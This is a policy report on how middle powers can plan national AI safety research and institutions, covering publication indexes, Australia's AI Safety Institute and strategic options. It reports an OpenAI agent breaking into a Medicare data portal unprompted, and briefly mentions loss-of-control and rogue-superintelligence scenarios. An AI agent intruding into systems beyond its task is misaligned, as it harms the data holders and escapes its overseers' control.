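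The United Kingdom is exactly average, despite its influential AI Security Institute. Much of such an institute's work, such as testing models before release, need not result in a paper. ETO's *Documentation* warns that the data miss all non-public research and most research published in Chinese, and that nobody should use them alone to judge which countries are ahead.

When only the most-cited tenth of papers is counted, the index falls to about 1.2 for the United States, 1.0 for Germany and 0.7 for Britain. British safety papers are still cited more often than the average British AI paper. But so many other British AI papers are in the top tenth that safety makes up a smaller share of the country's most-cited work than of its AI research as a whole.

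The data can also change between analyses. ETO's earlier *Still a drop in the bucket* found that 30 percent of about 45,000 safety papers from 2018 to 2023, or roughly 13,500, had American authors. The newer count is only 11,829 for 2019 to 2024. Both counts could be right only if Americans published more safety papers in 2018 than in 2024, but their output grew by 66 percent between 2019 and 2024. The drop almost certainly comes from a revision of the data or of the method for identifying safety papers.

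### What counts as safety research

ETO deliberately defines AI safety research broadly, as work that helps AI systems do what their makers intend, with few harmful side effects, in real-world conditions. The definition covers research on alignment with human values, biased data, explainability and robustness to noisy images, but leaves out most work on privacy and public policy. Staff labelled a sample of papers by hand, and a machine learning model then classified the rest.

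Other researchers count different kinds of research. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses keywords to find papers on "responsible AI", including privacy, at six leading conferences. In *Whose fairness?*, Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026) count only research on AI bias, which they gathered from several academic databases and screened by hand.

| Source | Subject | Total | Leading countries |
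|---|---|---|---|
| ETO, 2019–2024 | AI safety, broadly defined | About 56,000 | US 11,829; China 6,772; Germany 2,588; UK 2,471 |
| Stanford HAI, 2025 | Responsible AI at six conferences | 1,521 | China 812; US 394; Singapore 112; UK 103 |
| Shrestha and colleagues, 2015 to early 2026 | AI bias | 692 | US 389; UK 79; China and Germany 60 each |

China comes second, first or joint third, depending on the source. The United Kingdom's position varies even more on the index. It has about 4 percent of the world's AI papers in ETO's data but contributed to 11 percent of the bias papers, for a rough index of 2.7. A British roadmap could therefore use data to describe the country as either average in AI safety or a specialist in AI ethics. The ethics index is less reliable because it combines two sources that cover different years and used different methods to find papers.

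Stanford HAI's ranking was the reverse a year earlier, in 2024, when the United States had 788 papers and China 322. Stanford HAI considers the change consistent with China's lead in AI publishing as a whole. That could explain China's rise, but it is harder to see how American output could halve within a year in a growing field. Drafters should wait for another year of data before concluding anything about American expertise.

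A government worried about frontier models needs a narrower definition than any of these. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) found nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier AI safety over the previous six months, while ETO's broad count averages 94 a month. Most of the research in the broad count would probably be of little use for finding out whether a new model can help build a biological weapon.

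### Small totals and old papers

A narrow definition of AI safety leaves few papers to count. For *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a language model sorted all 55,794 papers that three top machine learning conferences accepted from 2019 to 2026. It put fairness, explainability and factual accuracy in separate categories and classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2 percent, as AI safety. Only nine were about AI control, which aims to prevent a model from doing harm even if it tries to.

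Suppose a country had 500 papers at these conferences. With no paper on control, its index for control would be 0. With a single paper it would be about 12:

(1 ÷ 500) ÷ (9 ÷ 55,794) ≈ 12

One doctoral student could take the country from having no presence to appearing to lead the world. The problem is milder for safety as a whole, but a country with four safety papers out of 100 has the same index as one with 80 out of 2,000, and losing one safety paper would lower the first country's index from 2 to 1.5. Drafters should always print the number of papers next to the index.

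Pooling several years gives larger totals but hides changes over time. Safety's share of the papers at the three conferences rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026. If a country had kept its own share at 4 percent throughout, its index would have fallen from about 12 to about 0.5. India's low index in ETO's data hides a roughly fivefold rise in its safety share between 2019 and 2024.

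Researchers who move abroad cause a different kind of error. ETO assigns a paper to the country of the organisation the author listed at the time. In its own example, a professor moves from Texas to Tokyo, and the old papers still count for the United States. In the country with 80 safety papers out of 2,000, one team might have written 50 of the 80 before leaving for another country. The researchers who stayed would then have written 30 safety papers out of 1,950, or 1.5 percent. Their index would be below 0.8, but the official figure would still be 2.

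Migration patterns can change quickly. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, according to Stanford HAI, and by 80 percent in the last year alone. Those preparing a roadmap need to know who works in the country now, so calling each of the main research groups may be more useful than ten years of publication data.

### Fields close to safety

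If a country has too few safety papers for a useful index, its record in related fields may be a better guide. Zhou and colleagues measured how closely two AI topics are related by how much their authors overlap, then compared the 1990s, the 2000s and 2010 to 2021. Countries were more likely to develop a new specialism if they already specialised in related topics, and papers close to a country's existing specialisms were more likely to be among the most cited.

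Their measure, called density, is the share of an activity's total relatedness that comes from fields in which a country already specialises. Suppose that testing autonomous robots has a relatedness of 0.6 to robotics, 0.3 to software verification and 0.1 to image processing, and is unrelated to everything else. A country that specialises in robotics and software verification, but not image processing, has a density of 0.9. A country that specialises only in image processing has a density of 0.1, and would probably find it harder to start testing robots.

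For a small country, asking which of its engineers already do work similar to safety research is more practical than asking whether it leads the world in safety. But the finding is a correlation over decades, and safety research has changed greatly in a few years. A country that only moved into neighbouring fields might also neglect a risk that none of its researchers work close to.

### Lists of strengths

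Most roadmaps identify a country's strengths through interviews rather than an index. The World Bank handbook's main tool for this is the SWOT table of strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats. Strengths and weaknesses are features of the country, while opportunities and threats largely come from outside.

| | A question from the handbook | An answer from Sri Lanka |
|---|---|---|
| Strengths | What AI expertise and talent does the country have? | A technically competent workforce with strong English |
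| Weaknesses | What gaps in digital infrastructure slow down AI adoption? | Too little infrastructure for advanced applications |
| Opportunities | Could the country become a regional hub or a niche specialist? | Becoming a destination for high-quality AI and data talent |
| Threats | How could public scepticism affect adoption? | Resistance from people who don't understand AI's benefits and risks |

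The table is quick to make and easy to discuss, and it can show things that a publication count would not, such as a lack of support from state institutions. But safety hardly appears in the questions about strengths. It is listed mainly under threats, as one of several "ethical challenges and risks", so a team that follows the template may never ask whether the country could be good at safety work.

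The handbook also lists 15 roles that firms in poorer countries could take in the AI value chain, the series of activities that leads from raw data and chips to finished products. The roles fall into four groups (services, applications, models and hardware) and range from labelling data to recycling old equipment. Bjurman Bergman and Appaya give examples such as data labelling in Uganda and chip packaging and testing in Vietnam. None of the 15 roles is testing or auditing AI models. A drafter could easily add it, since a country that already labels data in its own languages has people who could check a model's answers in those languages.

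In the handbook, "comparative advantage" usually just means something a country has or does well. For example, it describes Malaysia's AI policy as building on a comparative advantage in palm oil. Malaysia may well produce palm oil at a low opportunity cost, but that does not show it can develop AI for plantations at a low opportunity cost, because its software engineers might be worth more to its electronics industry.

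National case studies can give more context, such as why a strength exists or how fragile it is. The International Science Council's *Preparing National Research Ecosystems for AI* (2026) collects 26 of them, mostly on small and medium-sized countries, written by contributors who know the local research system. It rates each country's AI strategy, computing power, workforce planning and funding as mature, emerging or absent. It also notes that Kenya, Rwanda and Fiji depend on foreign research funding and computing, which may limit the capacity they can build in the long term.

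But the studies are about using AI in science, not about making AI safe, and the contributors wrote them at different times between 2024 and 2026. The ratings don't include costs. A government can learn from a "mature" rating for computing power that its researchers have computers, but not whether they should use them to test models or to forecast floods.

### From strengths to comparative advantage

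A SWOT table does not show how much of one kind of research a country gives up to do more of another, or how that compares with other countries. In the first example, A's table would list evaluations and interpretability as strengths, while B's would list both as weaknesses because its researchers are slower at each. B's government might then abandon safety research, although the two countries would get more done if B specialised in interpretability.

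A real strength may be less distinctive than it looks from inside the country. Sri Lanka's English-speaking engineers are an asset, but India has far more of them. Sri Lanka's engineers could also do other work. If one can earn much more for the country by writing banking software than by testing models, choosing safety testing means giving up that extra income, even if the engineer would be good at it.

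Bjurman Bergman and Appaya suggest that countries with abundant clean energy, such as Kenya and Morocco, could attract AI development. Whether that is a comparative advantage depends on what else the country could use the electricity for. It gives up little if a data centre uses power that nobody else can reach, but could give up a great deal if the data centre takes power from factories.

Drafters can turn a list of strengths into a rough assessment without much data. They can pick three or four products, such as a safety test in the national language or a bias audit of a hospital system. They can then ask research groups at home and in a few partner countries how many months of work the last one took, how good it was, and what the team would have done otherwise. The answers would be imprecise, but large differences in opportunity cost would still be visible. If the differences were small,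 the country could choose on other grounds and would lose little from a wrong choice.

### Does trade theory fit safety work?

In Ricardo's example, Portugal has to pay for English cloth. Much safety research, by contrast, is a public good, because anyone can use a published result and one country's use leaves no less for the others. The LessWrong count of safety papers is an example, as its creators put all their data and code online. Country B could read A's published evaluations without producing any interpretability studies in return.

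The case for specialisation still holds. The 20 researchers produce more when each country does the work for which it gives up the least other work. The gain may be greater than in trade, because a second copy of a study adds little except confirmation, while a second bale of cloth is as useful as the first. But an exporter earns money from specialising, whereas a country that pays for public research shares the benefit with everyone, so each government is tempted to leave the work to others. Comparative advantage gives countries no reason to agree to do the work, though it can help them divide it up once they have agreed.

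Public research results also don't always apply in other countries. Shrestha and colleagues found that 49 percent of the bias papers had a first author in the United States. They worry that methods developed in a few countries may not work elsewhere, and mention earlier research in which language models showed different biases in a Nepali context. Researchers in Nepal can download an American fairness test for free, but the test may not detect the bias that affects Nepalis. Someone has to look for that bias locally, even if it takes them twice as long.

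Trust is another reason for a country to do work that a partner could do more cheaply. CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards* observes that governments do not want to depend on AI companies' own claims or on classified American assessments. A government may want people who answer to it to evaluate a model that will run in the country's hospitals. It would also need some evaluators of its own to tell a good foreign evaluation from a bad one.

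Finally, a government may want influence more than research output. Liu (2026) argues in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* that middle powers gain influence from complementary strengths in the supply chain rather than from scale. The Netherlands, for example, has ASML, whose machines are essential for making advanced chips. This kind of influence depends on how hard a country is to replace. If 20 countries could do interpretability research as cheaply as B, interpretability would still be B's comparative advantage, but B would have little bargaining power.

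The comparison with chips has limits, because a country cannot withhold published research the way it can block the export of a machine. A country is more likely to gain influence from safety work through things that others cannot copy and that a publication index barely measures, such as experienced staff, access to unreleased models, or a record of reliable tests that foreign regulators accept.

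A country may therefore have good reasons to depart from its comparative advantage, but it should know what it would give up. If B keeps two of its ten researchers on evaluations so that it can check A's results, it gets four evaluations a year and gives up four interpretability studies. Its government can then decide whether an independent check is worth losing those studies.

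## What middle powers are advised to specialise in

Few governments know what they would give up by choosing one kind of safety work over another, so they tend to rely on expert argument and opinion. The experts often work in fields that would benefit from their advice, and data can rarely settle their disagreements. A government can still ask of every proposal how much leverage it would give the country over those who control frontier AI, what it would cost, and whether it would reduce the risk of harm or only improve the country's position.

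Australia is a good place to start, because its experts disagree about what a single body, the Australian AI Safety Institute, should do.

### What Australia's institute does

The Australian government announced its AI Safety Institute, part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, on 25 November 2025. In *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, the responsible ministers, Ayres and Charlton, gave it the task of evaluating new AI capabilities, sharing information and supporting timely action on risks. The institute's *About us* lists three goals: to test new models and applications, to help regulators and agencies respond to emerging harms, and to shape AI development and international governance in Australia's interests. Existing agencies remain responsible for AI harms in their own areas, according to the department's *Keep Australians safe*, and the institute advises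 them.

By July 2026, Australia's AI Safety Institute had begun testing frontier systems, according to the Attorney-General's Department. It had also arranged research with CSIRO, the national science agency, on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, and had finished a project with the Gradient Institute on what can go wrong when AI agents interact. The law professor Kimberlee Weatherall (2026) reports in *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* that the AI Safety Institute's head, Kate Conroy, plans to work on both frontier risks and harms that already affect Australians, especially marginalised people.

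That is a lot of work for a small budget. The table compares Weatherall's figures with those in *Sovereignty through managed dependence*, Hannah Merchant's 2026 report for the United States Studies Centre, a research centre in Sydney.

| Country | Weatherall's figure | Merchant's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | A$29.4 million over four years | A$7.5 million a year |
| United Kingdom | About A$460 million in the 2025 spending review | £66 million (A$132 million) a year |
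| Canada | About A$50 million over five years | C$10 million (A$11 million) a year |
| Singapore | About A$11 million a year | – |

If a specialist costs A$250,000 a year, Australia's budget would pay for about 30 people to cover all three goals, with nothing left for computing power.

### A narrow institute or a large one

Merchant would solve this problem by having the institute do less. Merchant argues that Australia cannot avoid depending on the United States for frontier AI, so it should negotiate guaranteed access using assets that the Americans need. An asset gives leverage if the AI supply chain cannot work without it, the United States cannot design out the need for it, and few other countries can supply it.

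Ordinary model evaluation does not meet the last condition, because ten governments belong to the international testing network and private firms sell similar services. Merchant thinks classified evaluations are scarcer. These test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and they require the trust that exists within Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Australia also has a A$9.9 billion, ten-year programme to expand its cyber forces, whose skills resemble those that evaluators need. Merchant would confine the institute to national security evaluations and have it lead joint Five Eyes tests of adversaries' models. Other bodies, such as the new Office of AI in the prime minister's department, would coordinate policy and support regulators.

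Merchant calls this Australia's comparative advantage, but the report mainly shows that Australia has a strength few countries share. Comparative advantage also depends on what the cyber specialists would otherwise do, and that work could be valuable, given that most Australian government entities fell short of their cybersecurity requirements in 2024. Australia's leverage may also be short-lived. Britain belongs to the same alliance and spends almost 18 times as much on its institute. Merchant warns that another partner could move first or that the United States could do the work itself.

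Kate Chaney, an independent member of Australia's parliament, wants the country's AI Safety Institute to receive up to A$100 million a year, about 13 times its current budget, according to *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* (Pearls and Irritations). Chaney expects this to put Australia alongside Britain as a world leader, attract companies that do testing and compliance work, and give regulators enough expertise to avoid heavy-handed rules. Good Ancestors, a charity that works on AI policy, had already argued in its *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26* (2025) that an institute would help Australia win a share of the AI assurance market.

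Chaney's main evidence is that the UK institute was able to test Mythos, an Anthropic model with dangerous hacking abilities, and Australia was not. Chaney attributes this access to funding. Money probably helped, but leading companies had promised Britain access in 2023, before any other country had an institute. Australia might therefore not get the same access even if it matched the UK institute's budget.

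The business case is also uncertain. Merchant reports that British assurance firms earned about £1 billion in 2024 and could earn more than £6.5 billion by 2035. These figures support both Chaney's belief that there is a market and Merchant's belief that Australia would be entering a crowded one, but they do not show how much of the revenue Britain owes to its institute. Chaney's proposal would address more kinds of risk than Merchant's, but would cost far more.

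Other Australians had argued about the institute's purpose before it opened. In *Time for an Australian AI safety institute?*, Greg Sadler, chief executive of Good Ancestors, regarded malicious use and loss of control as national security issues and suggested putting "security" in the institute's name. The Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering (ATSE, 2025) wanted an institute that would also help legislators and businesses, on subjects from model security to AI-driven crime. The Strategist's *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer* argued that an institute would make Australia less dependent on other countries' expertise, which those countries could otherwise use as leverage.

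### The poll of 139 professionals

In late 2025 Good Ancestors polled 139 professionals with expertise in AI safety and policy about the planned institute. According to Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026), 58.2 percent wanted it to work on both catastrophic frontier risks and broader issues such as privacy and bias. Another 30.6 percent wanted it to work only on catastrophic risks, and 11.2 percent only on broader harms. These percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of people out of 139, so some respondents must have skipped the question.

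The poll's respondents were a group of interested specialists, so its results can't be generalised to all Australian experts. Good Ancestors had campaigned for the institute, and people who hoped to work there were probably more likely to respond. Still, most respondents wanted a broad institute, even though one might expect such a group to favour frontier risks. None of the three reported options matches Merchant's proposal, which leaves out some catastrophic risks as well as everyday harms.

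The answers about recruitment may be more useful, since the respondents are the people the institute needs to hire. International connections would attract 67.9 percent of them, while an overly bureaucratic culture would put off 90 percent. More than half said they would not join if funding was below A$10 million a year, and the actual budget is below that. The institute has still found in-house specialists, but it may have had fewer good candidates to choose from.

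### What the Medicare breach changed

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it in September. On 10 November it announced plans for a separate AI safety regulator (ABC News, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, 2026). The institute would carry out the independent tests of AI models and work more closely with the cyber agencies (Stanciuc, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*, 2026).

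The closer link with cyber agencies fits the advice in Merchant's report, which had come out in August, but the breach also shows a weakness in a narrow mandate. The agent came from an American company, not an adversary. A test of whether a model can help an attacker would not necessarily reveal whether it will break into a website that nobody told it to attack. A regulator that can fine companies will also need evidence about ordinary commercial products. It may have to defend some of that evidence in court, where classified test results would be hard to use.

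The new role strengthens the case for more money, though not necessarily for A$100 million. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the plan would find capable testers, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A sensible budget would be based on an estimate of how many models the regulator will want tested each year and how many people each test takes. Neither side in the dispute has published such an estimate.

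### Holding a bottleneck

Experts disagree about what a country should contribute to a world with advanced AI. Their proposals vary widely in cost, and the ones that offer the most leverage differ from those that do the most for safety.

| Advice | Leverage | Cost | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a bottleneck in the AI supply chain | High until others can copy it | Low if the industry already exists | Mostly indirect |
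| Build sovereign capability | Depends on the route | From a purchasing rule to billions | Fewer failures if a supplier cuts off access |
| Keep enough capacity to choose suppliers | Moderate if governments buy together | Several hundred billion dollars | More control over critical systems |
| Pool resources to build frontier models | Very high if it works | About $500 billion over four years | Uncertain |
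| Test AI in local languages and settings | Low | Low | Direct |

Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow, argued in 2025 that middle powers should not try to build frontier models, because they lack the energy, computing power and talent. He advised them to specialise instead in something outside AI that limits what AI can achieve in the real world. If AI designs a new vaccine in a day, for example, someone still has to manufacture it. His examples include chipmaking in the Netherlands and Taiwan, robotics in South Korea and Japan, and manufacturing in Germany.

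The argument that allies have leverage over the United States rests on the idea that AI multiplies a country's existing capacity. Suppose the United States has 100 units of industrial capacity and a rival has 150. American AI triples output to 300, while the rival's weaker AI multiplies output by 2.5, to 375. If allies add 50 units of capacity to the American side, its output rises to 450. Without them, the United States would need AI that multiplies output by 3.75 to match its rival. It therefore has a reason to offer its allies access to models and protection from AI-powered attacks.

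This leverage lasts only until the United States can build the capacity at home, which advanced AI may help it do. Leicht doubts that American leaders would count on this during a close race with China. A country can also lose a bottleneck by selling it. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) calls Britain's failure to keep the company a major strategic loss. It advises governments to concentrate on one or two niches and give themselves the power to block foreign takeovers.

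Merchant's analysis of gallium, a metal used in chips, shows how to check whether a country controls a bottleneck. A planned refinery would give Australia about 32 percent of the processed gallium produced outside China by 2028–29. A second refinery could raise this to 55 percent, and Merchant thinks only the larger share would give real leverage. The projections assume that every announced plant opens on time and runs at full capacity.

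Merchant also argues that a close ally should never threaten to withhold what it supplies, because its value to the United States rests on trust. But if the Americans know that the gallium will always arrive, they have less reason to offer access to AI in return. Merchant's best counterexample is AUKUS, the defence pact through which Australia gets advanced American military technology without making threats. The record in AI is less encouraging. In June 2026 an American directive cut off all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with no exemption for Australia despite its loyalty.

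A gallium refinery could reduce AI risk indirectly if Australia traded the metal for early access to models that find software flaws, and then fixed the flaws before attackers found them. The refinery does not make any AI model safer, so the terms of the trade matter more for a safety roadmap than the gallium bottleneck.

### Sovereignty and the freedom to choose

Chatham House defines "sovereign AI" as the ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with national interests. By that definition, a country can have sovereign AI without being self-sufficient or building a frontier model. Chatham House describes four routes to sovereign AI and recommends different ones for different countries.

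Specialising is close to Leicht's advice. Aligning means committing to one superpower in return for access, as the United Arab Emirates did by joining Stargate, an American data centre project. Merchant's plan for Australia is a version of this. Aligning is quick, but it leaves a country few options if its partner's priorities change. Countries can also share, as European Union members do by pooling money for computing, although most still depend on American cloud companies. Hedging means combining suppliers, as Japan does by buying American chips and cloud services while developing Japanese-language models for government use. It requires skilled staff and can make every supplier's government suspicious.

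Some Australians want more independence than this. In October 2026, technology leaders told a Senate committee that Australia should build AI capability from the ground up, and that the government should buy from local companies even if that meant bypassing free trade agreements (Hendry, 2026, *'Get serious' on sovereign AI, tech leaders urge Canberra*). Merchant rejects a similar proposal to spend A$4.5–5 billion over five years on government-owned "AI factories", because the money would buy a model that lags behind the frontier. That model would be too weak to replace better ones if the United States restricted access to them, and importing would be cheaper if it did not.

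That reasoning is convincing for cyber defence, where an opponent may have the best model available, but weaker for a hospital that uses AI to summarise patient records. After the June directive, Anthropic suspended the two models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. A hospital that relied on them could have switched to an older model. Chatham House recommends that countries that hedge set aside money and negotiate with alternative suppliers in advance, so they can switch quickly. This kind of sovereignty costs little and prevents harm, though it gives a country little leverage.

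Chatham House also advises aligned countries to keep enough technical staff to monitor and evaluate foreign systems. A safety institute could do that work. Chatham House adds that leadership in regulation can raise a country's standing, much as chipmaking or cheap energy can.

*Middle power AI agency* (2026), published by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, proposes "modular sovereignty", in which middle powers build alternatives in some parts of the AI supply chain and accept dependence in others. They would focus on industrial AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and other critical systems, where buyers care about who controls the technology. China installed 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, so competing with it on price would probably fail.

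Governments would create the market by committing part of their purchasing to one another's suppliers. EU public bodies spend about €2 trillion a year, and 0.5% of that would equal the €10 billion in public money on offer for Europe's planned AI gigafactories. But the whole effort would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, and Brookings admits that current instruments could plausibly provide only tens of billions.

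Japan's Noetra project, which is developing models for robots with investment from 44 companies and organisations, shows how much middle powers would still depend on the United States. It plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which are subject to American export controls. Washington might also object to a separate alliance. Brookings cites a draft letter in which the State Department tells partners in AI supply chains not to join "duplicative initiatives" that conflict with American expectations.

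Buying from a trusted country could improve safety by making AI systems easier to regulate. If a Japanese company runs the AI in a Japanese power grid, a Japanese regulator can inspect it and order changes. The system can still fail as badly as a foreign one, so someone has to inspect it. The Brookings plan includes shared testing facilities, but mostly for developing products.

### Building a frontier model together

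Leicht later estimated what it would take for allied democracies to build their own frontier model. By June 2026 the estimate was about $500 billion over four years, and Leicht expected each six months of delay to add about $100 billion. Leicht's ideal group is the EU, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Korea and Japan. Leicht still prefers that countries specialise in bottlenecks, and compares the model to a warplane, which a country buys to have it, not to make a profit.

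Even if countries shared the cost, the project would still depend on the United States for about three million advanced Nvidia chips and, at least at the start, coding agents. The United States could withhold both, or retaliate with tariffs and cuts to intelligence sharing. Leicht thinks the project probably won't happen, but sees no other way for these countries to be certain of having frontier AI.

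The project could improve safety or weaken it. The partners could agree to stricter testing than private companies accept, and their own regulators would have full access to the model. But the project would start years behind, and the partners, having spent hundreds of billions, would want it to catch up. Under that pressure, the team might well take the same safety shortcuts as its competitors.

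### Testing in local languages and settings

Some AI safety advocates in Asia recommend a much cheaper specialism: countries with little computing power could check how AI systems behave in their own languages, industries and public services. Singapore has moved in this direction with its AI Verify Foundation, which supports the testing of AI systems that organisations use. South Korea's safety institute evaluates the models in a national competition every six months. Japan has strong engineers and a safety institute, but critics say it has not settled on a research niche that would attract foreign talent.

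Small countries can also contribute to joint work. Australian researchers took part in the international network's tests of how AI performs across different languages. The same approach could suit Latin America. Developers have commercial reasons to test their models in Spanish and Portuguese, but fewer to test them in Quechua or Guaraní, so a local team could find failures that nobody else is looking for.

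Local testing gives a country little leverage over developers, who can usually ignore a small market. It can still reduce harm even if the developer does nothing. If a test shows that a farming tool gives bad advice in one region, for example, the agriculture ministry can warn farmers the same week. The main danger is that the country mistakes local testing for complete protection, since a team that checks medical advice in Guaraní will not find out whether the model can help someone build a biological weapon.

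### Do safety advocates misjudge middle powers?

Anton Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (January 2026) argues that safety advocates in middle powers concentrate on the wrong problem. They try to influence how American and Chinese companies develop AI, through European law, treaties and calls for "red lines" at the United Nations. Leicht thinks this is unlikely to work, because an American developer can ask its government to intervene once a rule becomes a real burden, and middle powers have other reasons to avoid a fight with Washington.

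Leicht also thinks the approach does damage. American politicians can dismiss safety measures as a foreign import. At home, advocates seem willing to use their country's limited influence for a global mission, and some have been reluctant to support European frontier models because another competitor could speed up the AI race. This makes them less credible on subjects where governments would otherwise welcome their help.

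Leicht advises middle powers to prepare for the effects of AI. Criminals may target rich middle powers whose governments are slow to prepare, so these countries need better defences against misuse. If AI replaces workers and the profits go to American companies, a middle power will find it harder to tax and redistribute those profits. Fear of falling behind could also lead to conflict between countries. Unlike most advice about bottlenecks, this programme would directly reduce risk.

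One objection Leicht anticipates is that a law such as the EU's AI Act only sets conditions for selling in Europe and doesn't govern development abroad. Leicht answers that companies can't feasibly build separate products for Europe, so strict conditions change development anyway. But that answer implies that a jurisdiction with a large market can influence developers if it enforces its rules, so Leicht's case depends on the prediction that it won't.

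Another reply is that the AI Act would have passed anyway and that safety advocates improved it. Leicht doubts it would have passed anyway, because the advocates played a substantial part in passing it and their opposition would have mattered. Some advocates also believe that preventing a global catastrophe is in every country's national interest. Leicht responds that even if this is true, nobody has had much success persuading governments of it.

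The Medicare breach may have provided some of that persuasion. The agent had entered one of the Australian government's own websites, which was reason enough for the government to want outside tests of frontier models and rapid incident reports, even without a global mission. The same tests can also serve Leicht's goals. If a tester finds that a model can break into hospital software, they can tell the developer to fix the model and the hospital to fix the software.

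Leicht's prediction about enforcement is still untested, because Australia has announced its regulator but has not yet fined an American company. If Australia issues such a fine and it stands, middle powers will have more influence over developers than Leicht expects. If the US government objects and Australia backs down, the case for concentrating on domestic defences will be much stronger.

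## Looking ahead: how roadmaps deal with emerging risks

Australia announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2025. Less than a year later, after the Medicare breach, it announced a regulator. Few governments change their plans that quickly. A roadmap usually runs for three to ten years, while AI models can gain a new ability within months. If the length of the tasks that the best models can complete doubles every six months, it will double six times over a three-year roadmap, for example from one hour to 64 hours.

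Roadmap drafters have to plan for risks that nobody can describe well yet. They can ask experts to summarise the evidence, work through scenarios for the future, or learn from tests and accidents. None of these methods gives reliable dates for when risks will emerge, so a roadmap also needs to specify what would make the government act sooner than planned.

### The evidence dilemma

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, but evidence about its effects takes time to collect. Policy makers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work or even do harm. If they wait for conclusive evidence, AI may cause harm before they act. Companies face the same problem. In 2025, several released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological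 weapons, although the tests had not shown that they would.

World leaders started the International AI Safety Report series at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. They assess the evidence but do not recommend policies.

Bengio and colleagues define emerging risks as those that arise at the frontier of general-purpose AI capabilities. They concentrate on these risks because scientists understand them least, which makes the dilemma most acute. The report covers eight such risks.

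| Emerging risk | State of the evidence in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Scams, blackmail and fake intimate images | Many documented cases, but little systematic data on how common they are |
| Manipulation | AI text can persuade people as well as human text in experiments; real-world use is not yet widespread |
| Cyberattacks | Criminals and state-linked groups use AI; it is unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more |
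| Biological and chemical weapons | Models can give expert-level laboratory instructions; it is unclear how much practical obstacles still hold attackers back |
| Unreliable systems | Models invent facts, write faulty code and give misleading advice |
| Loss of control | Current systems lack the necessary capabilities but are improving in relevant areas |
| Job losses | No effect on total employment, but signs of lower demand for early-career workers in some occupations |
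| Loss of human autonomy | Early signs that reliance on AI weakens critical thinking |

Several of these emerging risks are already harming people. The list omits bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition covered but the new one leaves to other bodies, such as a United Nations scientific panel. A country that planned only from this list would miss those issues, just as one that relied on UNESCO's ethics questionnaire would miss frontier models, which it doesn't cover.

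Canada used an earlier edition of the International AI Safety Report as the first guide to its AI safety research priorities. In a foreword to the 2026 edition, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, wrote that it should help governments and others shape national strategies. The report is a convenient starting point for a small country that could not assemble 100 experts itself, although Bengio and colleagues warn that the risks may take different forms in different countries.

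Even an annual synthesis goes out of date quickly. The 2026 edition covers evidence published before December 2025. The first edition, published in January 2025, needed two updates that autumn because AI had advanced so quickly, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND.

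Experts can also respond faster by issuing shorter documents. On 16 November 2026, the European Union's chief scientific advisors and its ethics advisory group issued a joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They advise letting lower-risk uses of AI proceed quickly, while requiring stronger testing and human oversight for uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. Reversibility is a useful criterion when there is little evidence. For example, a town can switch off a faulty library chatbot more easily than a hospital can rehire radiologists it has dismissed.

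### Horizon scans and scenario exercises

Horizon scanning can identify a risk before there is enough research to summarise. In May 2023 intelligence analysts in Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, compiled a list of AI risks after consulting academics, companies and allied governments. Their *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Inventory* (2023) warned that unexpected leaps in capability were likely and could cause "moments of strategic surprise". The warning was sound but too general for any ministry to act on. The document was also for official use only, so outside experts could not build on it at the time.

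A scenario exercise goes further by having officials consider what they would do if a particular future arrived. On 26 March 2025, the Privy Council Office and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa for about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) presents the results.

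The organisers began with three uncertainties: how fast AI improves, whether people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier. They considered five possible answers for speed, two for control and three for the number of developers, which gives 30 combinations. They then picked five scenarios for 2030. Three involve superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities in most or all cognitive tasks.

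| Scenario | The world in 2030 | A suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | AI is only slightly better than in 2026, but more reliable and much more widely used | Encourage adoption and support displaced workers |
| Precarious Precipice | AI matches people at many computer tasks and could suddenly improve further | Develop ways to slow or pause the most advanced research |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more companies or states control superintelligent AI | Cooperate internationally to prevent war |
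| Hyperpower | A single company or state controls it | Create checks that stop one faction from seizing it |
| Rogue Superintelligence | Nobody controls it | Agree internationally to prevent its development |

The organisers favoured extreme scenarios because governments tend to neglect them, so the selection does not indicate how likely each one is. A drafter who treated all five as equally likely would be assuming a 60 percent chance of superintelligence by 2030.

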